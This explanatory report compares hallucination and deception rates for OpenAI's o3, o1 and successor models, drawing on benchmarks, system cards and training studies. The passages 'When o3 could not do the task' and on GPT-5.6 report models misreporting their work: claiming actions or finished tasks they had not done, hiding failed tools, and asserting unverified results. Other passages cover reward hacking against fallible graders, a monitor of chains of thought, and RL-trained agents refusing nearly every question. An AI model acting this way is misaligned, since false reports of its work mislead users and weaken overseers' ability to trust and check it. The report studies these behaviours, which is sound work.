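As on PersonQA, o3 declines to answer less often, which helps on questions that have an answer but hurts on those that don't. With 201 questions, the gap between the models is uncertain by about 7 points, half its size.

o3 ran at high reasoning effort and o1 at medium, so the conditions were not identical. Effort is unlikely to be the cause, however, because o3-pro, which uses the same underlying model, scored 23.4% at medium effort. The questions are also deliberately misleading, and the maintainer kept only those on which at least one model had invented an answer. The percentages therefore exaggerate how often either model would invent an answer in normal use.

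Which model makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how many questions have no answer. Let *u* be the share of a user's questions that the text does not answer, and count both kinds of mistake equally. o3 makes fewer mistakes than o1 when

24.8*u* + 4.0(1 − *u*) < 10.9*u* + 12.6(1 − *u*),

which holds if *u* is below about 0.38. A student asking about a textbook chapter will mostly ask things it covers, and o3 would serve that student better. A lawyer searching a contract for clauses that may not exist could easily be above the limit. If an invented answer is twice as bad as a missing one, the limit falls to about 0.24.

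The same blog post mentions similar findings from FACTS Grounding, Google's test of answers based on supplied documents, but does not discuss the scores. This is therefore weak evidence that hallucination rates rose from o1 to o3.

### Recalling facts without help

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt OpenAI's public test because they considered it repetitive and partly wrong. They report that the original includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and kept 1,000 hard questions. They also told the grader to accept a range of values for many numerical answers, and to treat a list of guesses with no final choice as not attempted.

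With tools switched off, o3 got 51.6% of the questions right and attempted 99.3%, so it got 47.7% wrong. This independently supports OpenAI's finding that o3 attempts nearly every SimpleQA question and gets about half of them wrong. Haas and colleagues also ran the original questions, and their results imply an accuracy of about 50% for o3, compared with 49% in OpenAI's system card. They did not test o1, so they could not confirm that the hallucination rate rose from o1 to o3.

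They add that models get nearly everything right with tools switched on. This is good evidence for OpenAI's argument that browsing reduces errors. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because its writers had to link every answer to a web page. A question about an obscure person with conflicting biographies online would test browsing harder.

The models' ranking can also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 and far more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which attempted only 35.5% of the questions. The table gives all three models' scores per 100 questions, again deducting *k* points for each wrong answer.

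| | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 51.6 | 50.9 | 19.2 |
| Wrong answers | 47.7 | 43.7 | 16.3 |
| Score with no penalty (*k* = 0) | 51.6 | 50.9 | 19.2 |
| Score with *k* = 1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −43.8 | −36.5 | −13.4 |

o3 comes first when wrong answers cost nothing and last when each one costs two points. GPT-5 overtakes it at a penalty of only about 0.18, although the two models are so close that sampling error could account for the difference. The reversal between o3 and Claude Opus 4 is much firmer, and it happens at a penalty of about 1.03. At two points per error, all three would do better to answer nothing and score zero.

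Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built such a penalty into its own test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no tools, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. SimpleQA Verified leaves that choice to the model. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

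100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

which is the same as setting *k* to 1. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, managed 4.8.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", but unlike OpenAI, they divide the wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Applied to the same PersonQA answers, this formula raises o3's rate from 33% to about 80% (33/41) and o1's from 16% to about 30% (16/53). The gap between the models widens because o1 usually declined when it lacked the right answer, while o3 usually guessed.

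On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. o3's successor still guessed often, even when instructed not to. The discussion of the results does not compare o1 with o3, so it does not show whether guessing increased between those two models.

### Legal and programming work

PersonQA and SimpleQA test short factual answers, while professionals often need long answers that include citations. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examines answers to the exam's writing task. An annotator identified every mention of a law or precedent and classified each one as hallucinated or not, so a single answer can contain many separately classified citations.

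| What o3 received | Sound citations | Hallucinated citations | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 445 | 236 | 34.7% |
| The question and examples | 397 | 177 | 30.8% |
| The question, examples and law | 426 | 126 | 22.8% |

The 34.7% is a share of citations and the 33% on PersonQA is a share of questions, so their similarity is a coincidence. The more useful comparison is between the last two rows of the table, where adding law to the prompt removed 51 hallucinated citations and produced 29 more sound ones. o3 became more reliable here without becoming more reluctant to cite, whereas o1's lower hallucination rate on PersonQA came with fewer right answers.

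*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* reports that o3 hallucinated more often than the other models, which it treats as a group. The hallucination rate in the study was highest for precedents, at 66.9%, compared with 14.8% for laws. Even with the best prompt, more than a fifth of the citations were false. The o3 result is a good reason to check each of its legal citations, but it does not isolate the change from o1 to o3.

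*RubberDuckBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, counts answers that contain at least one hallucination, such as a false statement about a project or a software library. o3 was one of the best models overall but still hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers (67%), compared with an average of 58.3% across models. With so few questions, o3's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, so the result isn't evidence that o3 hallucinated more than average. The paper's discussion of hallucinations doesn't include a figure for o1.

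### Which results bear on the rise from o1 to o3

None of these tests contradicts OpenAI's finding that o3 hallucinates more than o1, but only the two with supplied texts compare the models directly.

| Test | What counts as an error | o1 | o3 | Bearing on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, April 2025 | A summary that goes beyond its source | 2.4% | 6.8% | Extends it to summarising |
| Questions without an answer in the text, August 2025 | An invented answer | 10.9% | 24.8% | Extends it to reading a supplied text |
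| Haas and colleagues, September 2025 | A wrong answer from memory | Not tested | 47.7% | None, but confirms o3's SimpleQA score |
| Jackson and colleagues, November 2025 | A wrong answer from memory | No comparison | No comparison | None |
| Japanese bar exam, 2026 | A false citation | No comparison | 22.8% to 34.7% | None, but shows a high rate in law |
| *RubberDuckBench*, 2026 | An answer with any hallucination | No comparison | 67% | None, and the sample is very small |

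The two leaderboards make it much less likely that the rise was specific to OpenAI's questions about people. They do not replicate the headline figures of 33% and 16%, because that would require the PersonQA questions, which outsiders do not have. Developers can still check the smaller rise on SimpleQA until o1 leaves the API on 23 October 2026.

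## OpenAI's later tests on ChatGPT-style prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was published on 7 August, nearly four months after o3's release. It reports how often o3, included as an older model for comparison, made factual errors on the kind of prompts people type into ChatGPT. Although o3 could search the web, 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not include o1, so the test does not show whether o3 was less reliable than the model it replaced.

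### How OpenAI checked the answers

OpenAI gave each model prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A second model, also with web access, then picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them for major and minor errors.

Suppose a user asks about Ilse Maarten, the fictional mayor, and the model replies that she took office in 1994, governed a town of 12,000 people and later became a senator. If the town had 11,800 people and she never sat in the senate, the grading model might record one minor and one major error. Two of the three claims would then be wrong, and the response would count as having a major error.

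OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results. In the table, gpt-5-main is the faster model that succeeded GPT-4o.

| | o3 | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

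If OpenAI pooled all the claims to calculate the first row, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, 1.1 of them wrong, and GPT-4o made about 7.8, 1.0 of them wrong. OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, fits the comparison with GPT-4o well but not the one with gpt-5-thinking, which made nearly as many correct claims as o3 and less than a third as many errors.

The 12.7% is a share of claims in answers to everyday prompts, with the web available, so it does not correct the 33% on PersonQA. "Browsing on" means o3 could search, but OpenAI does not report how often it did.

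### How far to trust the grading model

OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims independently, and their judgments matched the grading model's 75% of the time. Agreement was far higher on SimpleQA, where the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference rather than determine on its own whether a claim is true.

When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grading model tended to catch more real errors than people did. This cannot explain all the disagreements if the sample resembled o3's ordinary claims. The grading model faulted only 12.7% of those, so even if people had accepted every claim it faulted, the disagreement rate would have been 12.7%, not 25%. Either the sample contained more disputed claims than usual, or people also rejected many claims that the grading model accepted. In the second case, o3's true error rate could be higher than the chart suggests.

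The same grading model checked all four models, so the large gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The 1.4-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too small to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of prompts. If the two models' results are independent, it would take about 6,600 prompts to distinguish a gap that size from chance.

Some experienced users had a very different impression of o3. After trying GPT-5 before its release, Willison wrote that he had not spotted a single hallucination, but that he had not recently spotted any in o3 either. If 22% of responses contain a major error, a heavy user should see several such responses a day. His questions may have been easier than average, or he may have steered o3 better than most people. He may also have missed errors that a grader checking every claim would have found.

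### The missing comparison with o1

In the card, OpenAI compares each new model with its predecessor, gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. This would explain o1's absence without implying that OpenAI wanted to hide it. But OpenAI had not entirely stopped comparing new models with o1, which it lists among the models that gpt-5-thinking beat on a general test of health answers.

Even if o3 and GPT-4o are level on ChatGPT prompts, o1 could have done better or worse than o3 on them, because the ranking of these models changes from test to test. GPT-4o's hallucination rate on PersonQA was about twice o1's, which would suggest that o1 does better than both. But on Vectara's summarising test, GPT-4o did better than o1, and o3 did much worse than either.

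On health questions, o3 was again roughly as reliable as GPT-4o, the model most people had been using, and much less reliable than GPT-5 with thinking, o3's successor. OpenAI tested several models for hallucinations on difficult health conversations that at least two physicians had validated. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives the failure rates as 12.9% for o3, 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 with thinking.

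### Long answers with and without the web

OpenAI also ran two public tests that require long answers, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact has one set of questions about broad concepts and another about specific objects, such as people or places. In FActScore, the model writes biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 as the grader. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims in a response, and another used web search to check them in batches of ten, marking each claim as true, false or unsure.

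The table gives the share of claims with an error, from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The browsing-enabled chart has no bars for GPT-4o.

| | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-4o, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
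| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The browsing-off chart covers seven models. Only the bars at 5.9%, 7.9% and 24.2% fit o3, because OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three tests. The GPT-4o figures are less certain because they depend on the order of the chart's legend. If GPT-4o's bars are instead the neighbouring ones, which appear to be gpt-5-main's, its rate on biographies is 6.9% rather than 5.6%, still far below o3's.

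o3 compares less favorably with GPT-4o in these results than on PersonQA, where their hallucination rates were close. When both models wrote biographies from memory, o3's share of false claims was about four times GPT-4o's. In a biography with 25 factual claims, o3 would get about six wrong and GPT-4o one or two.

One possible reason is that a PersonQA question fixes which fact the model must supply, while a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include. GPT-4o may have kept to well-known facts while o3 included details it could not recall reliably. OpenAI's "more claims" explanation could be part of this, but only if the extra claims were less reliable, because making more claims does not by itself raise the share that are false. OpenAI has not published the number of claims per biography, which would help settle the question.

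The best defence of releasing o3 was that its error rate was normal for ChatGPT. Results on everyday prompts support this for people who used o3 in ChatGPT with search available, but results on the biographies count against it for developers who called o3 without a search tool. OpenAI notes in the card that many API queries do not use browsing.

### What browsing fixed

Browsing cut o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% of claims. This is the clearest published evidence for OpenAI's argument that tests from memory understate o3's reliability when it can look things up.

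Browsing helped much less on LongFact, where it removed about a third of o3's errors on objects and a quarter on concepts. Even with browsing, o3's error rate was 4.5% to 5.1%, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o without browsing. Missing knowledge therefore cannot be o3's only problem. Vectara had already found that o3 added unsupported claims to summaries even when it was given all the facts, and o3 may do the same with search results.

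Because o3 graded its own answers, it may have accepted some of its own mistakes. If so, o3's true rates would be higher than the published ones, and its gap with the other models would be wider. It could also have wrongly rejected true claims, which would inflate every model's rate.

GPT-5 also depends on the web for some tasks. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* cites the researcher Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong when reviewing scientific literature, about half as many errors as GPT-4o.

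Results improved least on short questions answered from memory. On SimpleQA with browsing off, OpenAI now reported 54% accuracy and a 46% hallucination rate for o3, compared with 55% and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. The new model declined to answer about 5% of the questions and o3 declined none, which explains most of the difference in hallucination rate.

The o3 card had listed 49% and 51% for the same test. A shift of five points is too large for sampling error. An update to the model could be responsible, as with o1's changed PersonQA scores. But o4-mini's accuracy also rose, from 20% to 24%, which makes a change in the test or its grading at least as likely. Comparing o3's new 46% with o1's old 44% would therefore be a mistake. It would suggest that the gap had almost closed, when o1 might have improved just as much if it had been retested.

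### When o3 could not do the task

The card also includes tests for what OpenAI calls deception, when a response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI acknowledged that o3 "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken", claim to have finished tasks it had not, or invent past experiences. Transluce had reported the false claims about actions on the day o3 was released.

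OpenAI put both models in situations where the honest reply was that they could not do what the user wanted.

| Situation | Deceptive responses: o3 | Deceptive responses: gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 47% | 17% |
| A question that needs the web, with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| A question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

Search made o3 more accurate when it worked, but when it failed, o3's answers usually did not disclose the failure, so the browsing figures are only partly reassuring. OpenAI writes that its earlier models hallucinated information when a tool was unreliable. A user who sees that o3 has search available could easily mistake such an answer for one based on a search.

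o3's 87% rate on missing images may be partly due to the wording of the prompts. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, gave a deceptive answer in 88.8% of such cases when the prompt set strict output rules, such as replying only with an integer, and in 54% when the rules were more lenient. A model that must reply only with a number can't say that the image is missing without breaking the rules. OpenAI does not say how many of o3's prompts had strict rules.

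gpt-5-thinking had an advantage in these tests. OpenAI had trained it on tasks with disabled tools, missing content and impossible requests, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. On AbstentionBench, a test by outside researchers that includes unanswerable questions, the improvement was much smaller. o3 recognised 44% of the cases where it should abstain, and gpt-5-thinking 53%. The fall from 87% to 9% probably exaggerates how much more honest the new model was in unfamiliar situations. It does not make o3's own rates any less credible.

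All these situations are deliberate traps, so OpenAI also looked at conversations representative of real use. It had another model check the chains of thought for signs of deception, and this monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On examples with known answers, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If it did equally well on real conversations, the true rate for o3 was about 4.8 × 0.81/0.84, or 4.6%. The true rate could be lower, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when deception is rare.

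OpenAI estimates that roughly one in twenty o3 responses misrepresented something, counting minor cases as well as serious ones. This is the best available evidence of how often o3 made false claims when nobody was provoking it, which Transluce's study could not show. The estimate covers more than fabricated actions, so those must be rarer than the total.

The share of o3's responses with a major factual error was more than four times the model's deception rate. OpenAI may have used different conversations for the two measurements, but the size of the gap suggests that most of o3's factual errors showed no sign of deception.

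OpenAI again gives no figure for o1 in the card. OpenAI's 2024 count of intentional hallucinations in o1-preview can't be used instead, because it covered only invented information and was based on synthetic prompts.

### OpenAI's interest in a poor score for o3

o3's high error rate was awkward for OpenAI in April 2025, but by August it helped to sell GPT-5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* relayed the 22% as the starting point for an impressive improvement, but confused two measures. It describes the fall from 22% to 4.8% in the share of responses with a major error as a 65% reduction. That share fell by 78%, and 65% is the reduction in false claims.

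OpenAI chose the prompts, the grading model and the publication date, and outsiders cannot rerun the test on ChatGPT prompts. The o3 card had no comparable result. OpenAI may not have had this method ready in April, but it had already used a model to check o1-preview's answers to ChatGPT-style prompts, so it could probably have tested o3 on everyday prompts. Subscribers deciding how far to trust o3 that spring would have found the 22% figure more useful than a score on questions they could not see.

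OpenAI's figures for o3 are reasonable as rough estimates, because the company probably did not make the model look worse than it was. The revised SimpleQA score is better for o3 than the original, and OpenAI described GPT-5's improvement on that test as slight. OpenAI was also still selling o3 to developers. Vectara, which had no successor model to promote, had found o3 unreliable as well.

The size of GPT-5's lead is less certain. OpenAI used automated scores as a training reward to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, but does not say whether it did the same for factual errors. If it did, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the errors that a grading model catches while still making others. o3's error rate would be unaffected, but GPT-5's improvement over o3 would look larger than it was.

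Outsiders can check part of this, because the LongFact and FActScore questions are public and OpenAI printed its grading instructions in an appendix to the card. As long as the older models o1 and o3 remain in the API, anyone can have both write the same biographies and make the comparison that OpenAI left out.

### Later models and the disappearance of PersonQA

OpenAI has changed its hallucination tests since GPT-5, so its later figures do not continue the series that began with o3.

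| System card | Prompts in the hallucination section | Main result | PersonQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts and three public tests | 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3 | No |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | Level with its predecessors or slightly better | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | 3% fewer responses with an error than GPT-5.4 | No |
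| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 | No |

None of the four sections has a PersonQA result, and The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* also found none for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. PersonQA, the test behind the headlines about o3, therefore cannot show whether o3's successors improved. The test had obvious weaknesses, but OpenAI dropped it from its system cards without reporting scores for both o1 and o3 on a replacement.

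For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used the same kind of prompts and the same two measures as in August, but the results are not comparable. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking now made errors in 1.1% of claims, down from 4.5% in August, and had a major error in 7.3% of responses, up from 4.8%. Improvement in the model alone would not greatly lower one error rate while raising the other, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the way it divides responses into claims. GPT-5.2's scores of 0.8% and 5.8% therefore cannot be compared with o3's 12.7% and 22.0%.

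According to *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), the news site Mashable reported another set of average hallucination rates from the same launch: 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. These seem to be results with browsing off, since the article adds that GPT-5.2's rate falls when the model can browse. o3 had web access when it scored 12.7% in August and GPT-5 apparently did not have it here, so the 16.8% figure doesn't show that GPT-5 hallucinated more than o3.

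OpenAI's launch post and system card for GPT-5.2 also differ on how much the model improved. *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the launch post, reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The system card is more cautious, describing the model as level with its predecessors or slightly better. The post used the maximum reasoning effort, which may account for some of the difference.

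In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI switched to testing on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and warned that these are not typical of ChatGPT traffic. The new set leaves out plausible errors that nobody notices. It also favours new models, because OpenAI picked conversations in which its earlier models had failed.

GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. It gave almost the same explanation for o3 a year earlier, but o3's answers on PersonQA were less reliable than o1's, whereas GPT-5.5's claims were more reliable than its predecessor's.

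For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a measure of whether the model repeats the specific error a user had reported. GPT-5.6 did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also predicted that GPT-5.6 would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often in ChatGPT. Inside the company, however, GPT-5.6 once made the same kind of claim as o3's invented SymPy test. It edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had information showing that this was untrue.

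Deception rates have not fallen steadily either. OpenAI reported rates in ChatGPT traffic of 4.8% for o3, 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, though it may have changed its monitor between the o3 and GPT-5.1 measurements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It opens with the seven most important points about the launch's safety, including cyberattacks, jailbreaks and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not factual accuracy.

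## Experiments and theory on why o3 guessed more

In the o3 system card, OpenAI called for more research into why the model hallucinated more than o1. Later work explains much of why language models guess. Several teams trained open models with a method that rewarded only right answers, and the models largely stopped saying "I don't know". But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on o3, so the link between its training and its guessing remains an inference.

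### The incentive to guess

OpenAI's September 2025 post on hallucination summarises a longer paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. They argue that after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a model that always gives an answer will unavoidably make some errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

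The proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task. For a birthday the model has never seen, it can do little better than chance at the simpler task, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't because of how developers score them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a probability *q* of being right scores *q* on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, the average score for guessing is

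*q* − *k*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. (The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

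In its post, OpenAI illustrates the argument with two small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 24% | 46% |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and gained only 2 right answers, at a cost of 49 wrong ones.

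The example overstates OpenAI's progress, since the full-size gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly every question on the same test. OpenAI suggests in the post that abstaining may be easier for a small model, because a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence. But o4-mini was also small and hardly ever abstained, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

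### Why o3 guessed more than o1

The incentive argument explains why a model might guess, but not why o3 guessed more than o1. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning, and developers judged models mostly by accuracy when both came out, so something else must have changed between the two.

The amount of reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, since OpenAI increased it by an order of magnitude for o3. If the training gave no credit for "I don't know", more of it could have made the model less likely to abstain. This would fit o3's much higher attempt rate on PersonQA.

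This explanation fits OpenAI's other models less well. o3-mini, a reasoning model newer than o1, attempted far fewer of the PersonQA questions than o1 did, while GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning training, attempted more. These models also differ in size and knowledge, so the comparison does not rule the explanation out. But it suggests that a model trained with reinforcement learning can still be quite willing to abstain, depending on what the training rewards.

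OpenAI may therefore have changed the rewards as well as the amount of training. It also trained o3 to use tools while reasoning. A model that can usually look things up may get little practice at declining to answer, so it might keep answering when tested without search. This is speculation, and only OpenAI has the training records to check it.

### Rewarding the answer and discarding the working

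Transluce, the lab that found o3 inventing actions before its release, suggested two causes specific to OpenAI's reasoning models. One is that training may reward only the final answer. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the model would then get the same reward for "42, which I checked in Python" as for "42", even if it never ran Python. It would also get full reward for a lucky guess.

The other is that OpenAI discards the chain of thought between turns. While composing a reply, o3 can draw on its working, but only the visible reply remains when the user sends the next message. If the user then asks how o3 found a prime number, o3 no longer has the information it needs to answer. The honest response would be to say so, but a model with a strong habit of answering may make up a plausible history instead.

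This second explanation fits the prime-number conversation, in which o3's story became more elaborate as the user pressed it, but not PersonQA, which presumably asks each question on its own, so no earlier reasoning is missing. It also cannot explain a rise from o1 to o3, because it applies to both models. Transluce offered the two causes as hypotheses and did not test them. Someone with an open reasoning model could test the second by asking the same follow-up questions with and without the earlier chain of thought.

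In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI offers an explanation similar to Transluce's first hypothesis. It says that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI does not say that this kind of reward caused o3's false claims about its actions.

### Training the same model with different rewards

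The best test of whether rewards cause guessing is to start from one model and change only its training. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They rewarded only right answers. With every problem, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

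All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of maths word problems with no valid answer before training and 8% afterwards. Song and colleagues then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. With this mixture, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on ordinary school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The mixture had little effect on the smallest model, which needed about three times as many unanswerable problems.

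The same model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, compared with 9% after the standard training. But all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical, so the model may have learned to refuse factual questions in general, including ones it could have answered.

An experiment in *KARL* (2026) is closer to PersonQA because it uses factual questions that have answers. When trained with a reward that counted only right answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became more accurate but stopped abstaining altogether, and its hallucination rate was high. o3 differs from o1 in much the same way on PersonQA, with higher accuracy but more hallucinations.

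*TruthRL* (2025) explains how this can happen under GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes several replies to each question. Training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose a model writes one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". A two-level reward gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A three-level reward differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know". The table shows each reply's distance from the group average, before any rescaling.

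| Reply | Two-level reward | Distance from average | Three-level reward | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

The two-level reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training discourages both equally. If no reply in the group is right, all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. Training can therefore make abstention rarer but never directly encourages it. Wrong answers can still become more common, because reinforcing right answers also strengthens the general habit of answering.

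The size of the effect depends on the reward for abstaining, and the same reward can affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. When answering "I don't know" lost the model half a point, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct never did so and got 50.8% of the questions wrong. When it earned 0.3 points, the model gave that answer to every question. With the same 0.3 points, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct abstained on 41% of questions and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also gave fewer right answers.

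Rewarding abstention did not reduce hallucinations on open-ended questions, which resemble PersonQA more than multiple-choice questions do. The starting model said "I don't know" so rarely that the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. A developer whose model already rarely abstains may therefore need to show it examples of abstaining before a reward can help.

Even a small reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching and that refused 99.9% of the time after training with a reward of 0.05 for refusing. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, the agent should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. A version trained to imitate examples without refusals got 53% right, so the agent was capable of answering many of the questions. *KARL*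 describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when most answers are still wrong and refusing is the easiest way to score.

These failures also show a limit of the incentive argument. Kalai and colleagues calculate which behaviour earns the best score, but training does not always produce that behaviour. The failures help explain why a developer might hesitate to reward "I don't know", although OpenAI has not said whether it considered doing so for o3.

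### Questions that have no answer

Much of the other evidence comes from tests with unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good reply asks for it.

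Two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop appeared even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Developers taught both models to reason by training them to imitate written chains of thought from stronger models. They did not use reinforcement learning for this, although people often cite the result as evidence against it.

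In a smaller part of the study that bears more directly on o3, Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions whose results a program can check. This held for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

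Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Both findings suggest that training can suppress a model's expression of doubt without removing the doubt, which fits the idea that the reward depends on the final answer.

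All of this concerns a different skill from the one PersonQA requires. The dog question lacks information that the user could supply, but a PersonQA question has an answer that the model may not recall. A model could learn to notice that a weight is missing and still invent someone's birthday. *AbstentionBench* also cannot show whether o3 abstains less than o1, because Kirichenko and colleagues ran o1 but not o3, and OpenAI later published a score for o3 but not for o1.

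### Evidence against a simple link

Some reasoning models recall facts better than the models they came from. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, and found that the outcome varied with the kind of training. The table gives one example of each kind, with accuracy before and after reasoning training.

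| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation only | 9.7% to 7.4% | 64.1% to 63.0% |

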